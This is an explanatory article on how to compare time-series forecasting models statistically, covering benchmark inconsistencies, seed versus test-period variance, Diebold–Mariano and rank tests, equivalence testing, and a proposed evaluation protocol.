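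Tuning can matter more than the differences between models. On Weather at 96 steps, tuning lowered DLinear's MSE by 15 percent, from 0.198 to 0.168. The tuned iTransformer scored 0.164, so most of its apparent lead over an untuned DLinear would come from tuning. Input length is one important setting. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that most comparisons use 96 past values, although DLinear's developers had found that it needs at least 336 to fit well, so using the same input length for every model can put one at a disadvantage.

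Rankings also depend on which competitors are included and how wins are counted. iTransformer's share of wins rose from 33 to 71 percent when its developers averaged four similar electricity-transformer datasets into one. In *ModernTCN Revisited*, Akacik and Hoogendoorn similarly object that the paper on ModernTCN, a convolutional forecaster, overlooked earlier work on global convolutional models.

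Brigato and colleagues then added their own model, iPatch, which combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, against 3.43 to 3.71 for the others. But a Friedman test, which ranks the models on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce, found no evidence of any difference (p = 0.95). The models may still differ in quality, because a test on 14 datasets can detect only fairly large differences in average rank.

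They also compared the models in pairs with the sign test, which counts the datasets each model wins. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14, which they reported as significant with a p-value of 0.05, but the exact two-sided value is 0.057. Six models form 15 pairs, and about 0.9 of them would be expected to give a result this lopsided by chance. The finding is more credible if they planned this comparison in advance, which is plausible because iPatch is an upgrade of iTransformer, but it is still weak evidence for an improvement.

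*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to eight models, adding baselines from the most active architecture families. The researchers trained about 5,000 networks while searching for settings, and again found that slight changes to the setup or the error measure drastically altered the conclusions.

### Design details that outweigh the architecture

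Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, looked for the cause of such contradictions in details that papers often leave to the code. One is whether a model has local parameters. A global model uses the same weights for every series in a dataset, such as all 321 customers in the Electricity data. A hybrid model shares most weights but also gives each series a few of its own. TimeMixer is a hybrid and iTransformer is global, so a comparison of their original versions varies two things at once. Moretti and colleagues ran both models both ways, with three seeds, at a horizon of 96 steps:

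| Dataset | Model | Original form | Both hybrid | Both global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| Electricity | iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| Weather | TimeMixer | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.178 |
| Weather | iTransformer | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.170 |

In their original forms, TimeMixer has a lower MSE than iTransformer on both datasets, but the ranking reverses whenever the two are configured alike. The standard deviations are at most 0.002, so differences between random seeds do not explain the reversal. Local parameters do not always help. On Traffic, which records how busy the road is at 862 sensors, they raised iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435.

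Calendar inputs, such as the hour of the day, have a similar effect. The original version of iTransformer uses them, but the original PatchTST does not. On solar power data, iTransformer clearly leads in this comparison, with an MSE of 0.197 against 0.225. It loses that lead when both models use calendar inputs, because PatchTST's MSE falls to 0.196.

To compare architectures on equal terms, Moretti and colleagues built one simple forecaster and changed only the part that processes past values. They tried plain layers, a gated recurrent network (a relative of the LSTM), a convolutional network and two kinds of attention. The table compares the resulting range of MSEs with the effect of the two design details on the Transformer version.

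| Dataset | Effect of local parameters | Effect of calendar inputs | Range across five architectures | Range without the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Weather | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Traffic | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Solar | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The choice of architecture hardly matters on Weather, and on Traffic it matters less than half as much as calendar information. On Electricity, architecture matters about as much as the design details, but only because the recurrent network performs so much worse than the others. Solar is an exception because the range across architectures is larger than the effect of either design detail. The comparison is approximate because the architectures received 336 past values on every dataset except Solar, while the tests of design details used 96.

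Even a model's central component may contribute little. iTransformer's main innovation is attention across the series in a dataset. When Moretti and colleagues replaced this attention with plain layers that process each series separately, the MSE changed by at most 0.003 on Electricity, Weather and Traffic, and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar.

The choice of error measure can also change the rankings. On the Weather dataset, a linear model with separate weights for each variable had the lowest MSE of ten forecasters, 0.144, but ranked eighth by mean absolute error. Its low MSE makes sense because the 21 variables measure different physical quantities, so sharing weights among them is a handicap. The difference in rank suggests that the linear model makes fewer very large errors but more moderate ones.

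### Rankings that hold up

Some differences are too large for any of these choices to explain, such as DLinear's high error on the hourly dataset ETTh2. Brigato and colleagues measured an average MSE of 0.485 for DLinear, compared with 0.374 to 0.379 for the other four models. In independent runs and searches, Lu and colleagues found 0.470 for DLinear and at most 0.370 for every other model except Crossformer, which had a higher error than DLinear. A gap of 0.1 is roughly ten times the seed spreads that recent papers report for this dataset.

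Recurrent and convolutional networks also differ clearly on some datasets when they share inputs and configuration. In the tests by Moretti and colleagues, the recurrent network had an MSE of 0.147 ± 0.001 on Electricity, and the convolutional network had 0.130 with a standard deviation below 0.001. On Traffic, they had 0.390 ± 0.007 and 0.364 ± 0.003 respectively. They tied on Weather, and the gap of 0.007 on Solar is too small to be conclusive with three seeds. The shared setup makes these results better evidence about the two architectures than the 2021 ranks. However, each dataset had only one test period, and the COVID-19 study showed that a different split can reverse an order that looks secure across seeds.

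A large gap between models can be real but have a different cause from the one a paper gives. On Solar, with the same inputs for all models, DLinear's MSE was 0.246 ± 0.001, while every neural network in the comparison scored 0.203 or lower. Roughly half of this gap isn't due to DLinear being linear, because an ordinary linear regression, fitted exactly instead of by gradual training, scored 0.222.

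The gap to a weak baseline can also depend on how the baseline was trained. In the 2021 benchmark, the feedforward network trained with SGD finished last on all seven series, by a clear margin on six. The same network trained with Adam had about a third of the error on Rössler (0.147 against 0.431). The SGD network's last place is secure, but it reflects the training method, since the architecture is the same.

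A real advantage on one dataset can make an overall ranking misleading, as the MotorImagery results show. iTransformer's MSE of 1.69 there is less than half that of any of the other four original models, and it had the lowest error at all four horizons. That is a good reason to try it first on similar data. But across the other 13 datasets, its average MSE is only 0.003 lower than TimeXer's.

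## How to decide whether one forecaster is better

A claim that network A forecasts better than network B can mean that A would also do better in other training runs, at other times or on other series. The right test depends on which of these the researcher means.

| Claim | One repetition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A has the lower average error over seeds on this test period | a training run | t-test on the runs' errors, paired by seed |
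| These two trained networks would keep their order at other times | a forecast date, or a block of neighboring dates | Diebold–Mariano test or block bootstrap |
| A would also do better on new series | a series or dataset | Wilcoxon or Friedman test on ranks |

A small p-value for one of these claims is not evidence for the other two.

### Comparing runs seed by seed

For a paired comparison, the researcher trains both networks with the same n seeds and subtracts one error from the other for each seed. The statistic is

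t = d̄ / (s_d / √n)

where d̄ is the mean of the differences and s_d their standard deviation. With five seeds, the result is significant at the 5 percent level if t is above 2.78 or below −2.78. The test assumes that the pairs are independent and the differences roughly normal, so one failed run can spoil it.

Pairing helps if a seed tends to raise or lower both errors together, because the common part then cancels:

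s_d² = s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B

Here r is the correlation between the two networks' errors across seeds. It is likely to be positive if the seed controls something both networks share, such as the data split. But the same seed gives two different architectures unrelated starting weights, so r may be close to zero.

In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe time-series charts in words. To test the descriptions, they trained a second network to forecast each series from the text alone, using five seeds, and compared the results with paired t-tests. They paired the results by seed because they expected each seed to raise or lower all the scores together.

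Their figures give mixed support to the idea that pairing runs by seed makes a test more sensitive. On the ETTm2 dataset, their model's descriptions led to a mean error of 0.0541, against 0.0615 for a model that had learned to imitate a larger one (p = 0.016). The p-value implies that the seed-by-seed differences had a standard deviation of about 0.0041, but unrelated sets of runs would give only 0.0030, so pairing did not help. Against another competitor on the same data, pairing reduced the standard deviation from 0.0080 to 0.0064. The paired test is valid in both cases.

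A larger problem is that Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained each describing model only once. They used five seeds only for the second network, and they warn that retraining a describing model could change its scores by more than the noise they measured.

*GraphToolbox* (2026), a software framework for testing forecasters on networks of regions, includes an example with full retraining. The example forecasts French net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. Forecasting the components separately lowered the error by an average of 212 megawatts over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 81, which is a clear difference (t = 5.9). The two versions' own standard deviations were 58 and 47, so the difference between independent runs would have had a standard deviation of about 75. Pairing the runs by seed therefore didn't reduce the variation here either.

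### Why thirty seeds are not thirty test periods

The test period may happen to favor one of two equally good networks. This advantage is the interaction term in the additive model of a score, and averaging over seeds does not remove it. A statistical test that accounts only for variation between seeds can therefore show one network as clearly better.

Suppose A and B are equally good in the long run. Each network's error varies from month to month with a standard deviation of about 0.4 umbrellas, and from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.2. A researcher trains each network 30 times and tests them on a single month. The gap between their average errors has a standard error of 0.05 from the seeds, so any gap above about 0.10 is significant in a t-test. But differences between months give the gap a standard deviation of 0.57, so there is a significant winner in about 86 percent of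 months. With 300 seeds, that rises to about 95 percent. The winner does have the lower average error in that month, but this does not help anyone choose a network for the next month.

The same problem appears in Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, which forecasts a drought index for Bangladesh. The index compares rainfall with evaporation over the previous 3, 6 or 12 months. They trained five types of model on data up to 2018, with five seeds each, and tested them on the 72 months from 2019 to 2024. They measured skill as 1 minus the model's mean squared error divided by that of the persistence forecast, so a model with positive skill beats persistence.

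In one-month-ahead forecasts of the 12-month index, their convolutional network had a skill of 0.148, with a standard deviation of 0.042 across seeds. A 95 percent interval based on seeds alone would run from 0.10 to 0.20 and suggest that the network is clearly better than persistence. The published interval also accounts for the choice of test months, and it runs from −0.04 to 0.30.

Ahnaf and Sarkar calculated that interval with a block bootstrap. They drew blocks of 12 consecutive months at random, with replacement, until they had 72 months, then recalculated the skill. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Drawing blocks rather than single months preserves the similarity between neighboring months. They kept all eight regions of a month together because the regions share the same weather. They scored every model and the persistence forecast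 on the same drawn months, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. The interval is a rough estimate because 72 months contain only six separate blocks of this length.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two sets of forecasts over time. For each forecast date t, the researcher calculates the difference in loss, usually the squared error:

dₜ = (yₜ − ŷₜ,₁)² − (yₜ − ŷₜ,₂)²

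The statistic, as *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives it for a horizon of h steps, is

DM = d̄ / √( (γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)) / n )

where d̄ is the mean difference over n dates, γ₀ the variance of the differences, and γₖ the covariance between differences k dates apart. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. The covariances are necessary because the errors of overlapping multi-step forecasts are correlated.

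Suppose the mean difference over 100 dates is 1, with a standard deviation of 5. If the dates were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 and the statistic 2.0, just above the threshold for significance. If neighboring differences have a correlation of 0.4 and the horizon is two steps, the standard error is 0.67 and the statistic is 1.5, which is below the threshold.

A common correction for small samples multiplies the statistic by √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n), where n is the number of forecast dates and h is the horizon in steps. The correction barely changes the statistic for one-step forecasts over 966 days, but it cuts it by more than half for 12-step forecasts over 20 dates.

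If one date produces many forecasts, the researcher should first combine their scores into one value. *Dynamic conditional density network of wind vectors* (2026) averages the score over all sites and lead times for each starting time. Treating every site as a separate repetition would make the sample look much larger than it is. The paper then includes covariances up to lag 14, because forecasts that start within 14 days of each other overlap.

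*Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists the test's main assumptions: the series of differences should be stationary (in the original version of the test), there should be enough forecast dates, and the loss should match the purpose of the forecast. The drought study shows why the loss matters. Gradient boosting had a skill of 0.439 when forecasting the 3-month index three months ahead, the highest in the study. But it predicted none of the 119 drought months, so it would be a poor choice for a drought warning system.

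The calculation can also fail because the estimated variance can be negative, which leaves no real square root. For example, if γ₀ is 1 and γ₁ is −0.6, the sum is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens often with multi-step forecasts and few dates. Estimators that give distant lags less weight, such as the Newey–West estimator that Ahnaf and Sarkar used, avoid this problem.

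The test also takes the forecasts as given, so it doesn't account for how they might change with another seed. Diebold's retrospective, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) applied the test to 115 months of interest-rate forecasts from a random forest run with ten seeds. For bonds of four years or longer, the forest significantly outperformed a random walk on every seed. For maturities of one year or less, the sign of the test statistic depended on the seed.

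*GraphToolbox* shows how this can affect a leaderboard. For its main comparison on French electricity demand, it trained 46 types of graph network once each, and the best had an RMSE of 881 megawatts. Five new runs of that type averaged 927 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 31. The best of 46 single runs usually benefits from some luck, and a Diebold–Mariano test on its forecasts would not separate that luck from skill. After retraining the strongest types, *GraphToolbox* does not name a single best type.

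A researcher can run the test on each seed's forecasts separately or on the average of all seeds' forecasts, and Ahnaf and Sarkar did both. The result for the averaged forecasts applies to the ensemble, not to a single network.

### Rank tests across datasets

A researcher needs results from many series to claim that a model would do better on new ones. The researcher first averages over seeds, which leaves one error per model and dataset, so ten seeds on each of nine datasets count as nine repetitions rather than 90.

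The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two models across several datasets. Suppose A's error is lower than B's by 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 on six datasets. The test ranks these differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of A's losses. A lost once, by the smallest margin, so the sum is 1. If the models were equally good, all 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely, and only two would give a sum of 1 or less. Two more patterns are equally extreme in B's favor, so the two-sided p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06. The test assumes that the datasets are independent and that, if the models are equally good, the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero.

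For k models on N datasets, the Friedman test uses each model's average rank, Rⱼ:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · Σ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

The Friedman test compares the average ranks of k models across datasets. If the models are equally good, every average rank should be near (k + 1)/2 and the test statistic should be small. The p-value comes from a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is accurate only when there are enough datasets. Using ranks keeps a dataset with huge errors from dominating the result, but it also means the test ignores how much better one model is than another.

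Related datasets violate the assumption of independence. A model that wins on all six datasets has a two-sided p-value of 0.03. But ETTh1 and ETTm1 are hourly and 15-minute records of the same transformer, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 are records of another. If these are four of the six, there are only about four independent cases, and four wins out of four give a p-value of 0.125.

### Repeated random splits and the Nadeau–Bengio correction

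Researchers who repeat a random split J times often divide the standard deviation of the results by √J. That makes the standard error too small, because the training sets share most of their examples. The Nadeau–Bengio correction replaces the factor 1/J in the variance:

Variance of the mean = (1/J + n_test/n_train) · s²

The variance correction assumes that the correlation ρ between the results of any two splits equals the share of the data used for testing. The true variance of the mean over J splits is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), while the observed variance s² averages only σ²(1 − ρ), because it misses the variation that all splits share. The ratio of the first to the second is 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), and under the assumption about ρ, the last term becomes n_test/n_train.

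With 30 splits of 80/20, the factor rises from 0.033 to 0.283, so the standard error is multiplied by √8.5, or about 2.9. However many splits are run, the standard error cannot fall below half the standard deviation. In the perovskite study, which used 102 samples for training and 34 for testing, the standard error of the 13.8 percent average error would rise from 0.35 to about 1.15 percentage points.

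The correction changes only the estimated uncertainty, so it does not remove the bias caused by leakage. The formula for ρ also assumes that examples are independent, and neighboring windows are not. The correction suits random splits of separate patients or material samples, but it does not apply to 30 seeds on one fixed split, where every run uses the same test set.

### How many runs a small gap requires

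The number of runs per model needed to detect a gap δ is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s_A² + s_B²) / δ²

where 1.96 sets the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. In the S&P 500 study, the best LSTM and the best recurrent network had mean errors 0.09 index points apart, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.31. The formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.3136 + 0.0961) / 0.0081 ≈ 397

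Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.09 would take about 400 runs of each network, or 800 in total, which is more than the 720 in the whole study. With 30 runs each, the chance of detecting that gap is only about 12 percent, and a gap would have to be at least 0.33 to be detected reliably.

This gap isn't worth 800 runs. It is less than 0.2 percent of the error, and both networks do worse than persistence.

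A comparison with persistence needs more test days. Sitaula and Opitz report a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.15 for the recurrent ensemble. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, the test period would have to be about six times as long, or 23 years of trading days, assuming the market behaved the same way throughout.

### Showing that two models are about equally good

A non-significant result does not establish that two models are equal, since there may be too little data to detect a difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in each direction. Both tests pass if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

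For the two S&P 500 networks, the 90 percent interval for the gap runs from −0.11 to 0.29 points. The existing 30 runs are enough to show that the networks are equivalent on the study's test days if the margin is 0.5 points, but not if it is 0.2. For the recurrent ensemble and persistence, the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.3 points, so the ensemble could be noticeably worse even though the difference is not significant.

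*MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas in a benchmark of 30 methods for generating long artificial time series, using nine datasets and ten seeds, with methods paired by seed. Its unit of noise is the typical change in a simple random method's score from one seed to the next. In the main analysis, one method counts as better only if the difference is significant after correction for multiple tests and larger than one noise unit. Two methods count as the same only if they pass an equivalence test. All other comparisons are inconclusive.

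The rule changed one of Varshavskiy and colleagues' main results. Smoothing the joins between generated pieces made the artificial data less useful for training forecasters, with a corrected p-value of 0.03. But the median effect was only 0.77 noise units, so the verdict was inconclusive. The verdict would have been "worse" with half the margin and "the same" with twice the margin. They had fixed the margin before the main run, so they could not have chosen it to suit the result.

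Their margin is based on the randomness of the benchmark, and they note that it does not define how large a difference is acceptable for any particular use. A power company could instead set the margin at the smallest improvement that would save more money than switching models would cost. Basing the margin on noise also makes it easier to call two methods the same when the benchmark is less stable.

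### Rankings that change without a change of model

None of these tests covers the choice of scoring method. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, kept the models' predictions fixed and changed only the scoring. The order of the two models reversed in 13 of 57 checks on 21 pairs. Most of the data came from language tasks, mainly finding relations between people, places and other things in documents.

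Ten reversals came from switching between a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5 for all models and the thresholds from their own decoding methods. The other three came from replacing the original answer key with a revised one. The 57 checks share models and thresholds, so they are not independent. In the most prominent case, one model's lead of 0.031 became a deficit of 0.005, which is too small to distinguish from a tie.

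*GraphToolbox* reports a similar case in forecasting, where one graph network had a lower RMSE than gradient boosting in each of France's 12 regions, significantly so in ten. For the national total, the same forecasts had an RMSE of 881 megawatts, against 804 for gradient boosting, but the difference was not significant. The graph network's errors were more strongly correlated across regions, so they cancelled less when added up. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs regional or national forecasts, and running more seeds would not change that.

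Lu, Zhu and Li suggest scoring models under every reasonable rule and declaring a tie when the rules disagree. On translation data, the declared ties included all 14 reversals, but 66 percent of the ties for one language pair and 88 percent for another were false. Forecasters can often avoid false ties by choosing, before they see any results, the error measure that fits the intended use.

### A protocol

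The following procedure covers seeds and time together for two forecasters of one series.

1. Before scoring any test data, write down the horizon, the error measure, the main comparison and the equivalence margin.
2. Choose about ten test periods in time order, by rolling origin or repeated holdout. For each one, fit the scaling and choose the settings using only earlier data.
3. Train both models with at least three seeds for each period, and give both the same tuning effort.
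4. Score the persistence forecast on the same dates.
5. For each forecast date, average each model's squared error over its seeds, then subtract one average from the other. To compare ensembles instead, average the forecasts first.
6. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling blocks of dates, and resample the seeds as well. Blocks should be longer than the horizon. Check several lengths, as Zhang and colleagues did for HopFormer.
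7. Compare the interval with zero and with the margin. If there are several comparisons, correct for their number.
8. Publish the error of every run, including failed ones, and the forecasts if possible.

Ten periods with three seeds each require 30 runs per model, the same number that many studies use for a single period. Researchers who want to generalize to new series can repeat the procedure on many datasets and apply a rank test to the results.

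If 30 runs take too much compute, a researcher can train each model once per period, with a different seed each time. The differences between periods then include variation from both the period and the seed, although the researcher can't separate the two. Dropping weak candidates early also reduces the number of runs. Ahnaf and Sarkar trained all five model types for forecasts one month ahead, but only two per index for longer horizons.

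If a model takes weeks to train, the researcher may have to rely on one run. They can train the model on data from before the first test period, give it newer values as inputs, and apply the Diebold–Mariano test or a block bootstrap to the saved forecasts without retraining. The conclusion then applies only to that trained network. Two or three extra runs of the final model with different seeds would give at least a rough idea of how much the seed could change the conclusion.
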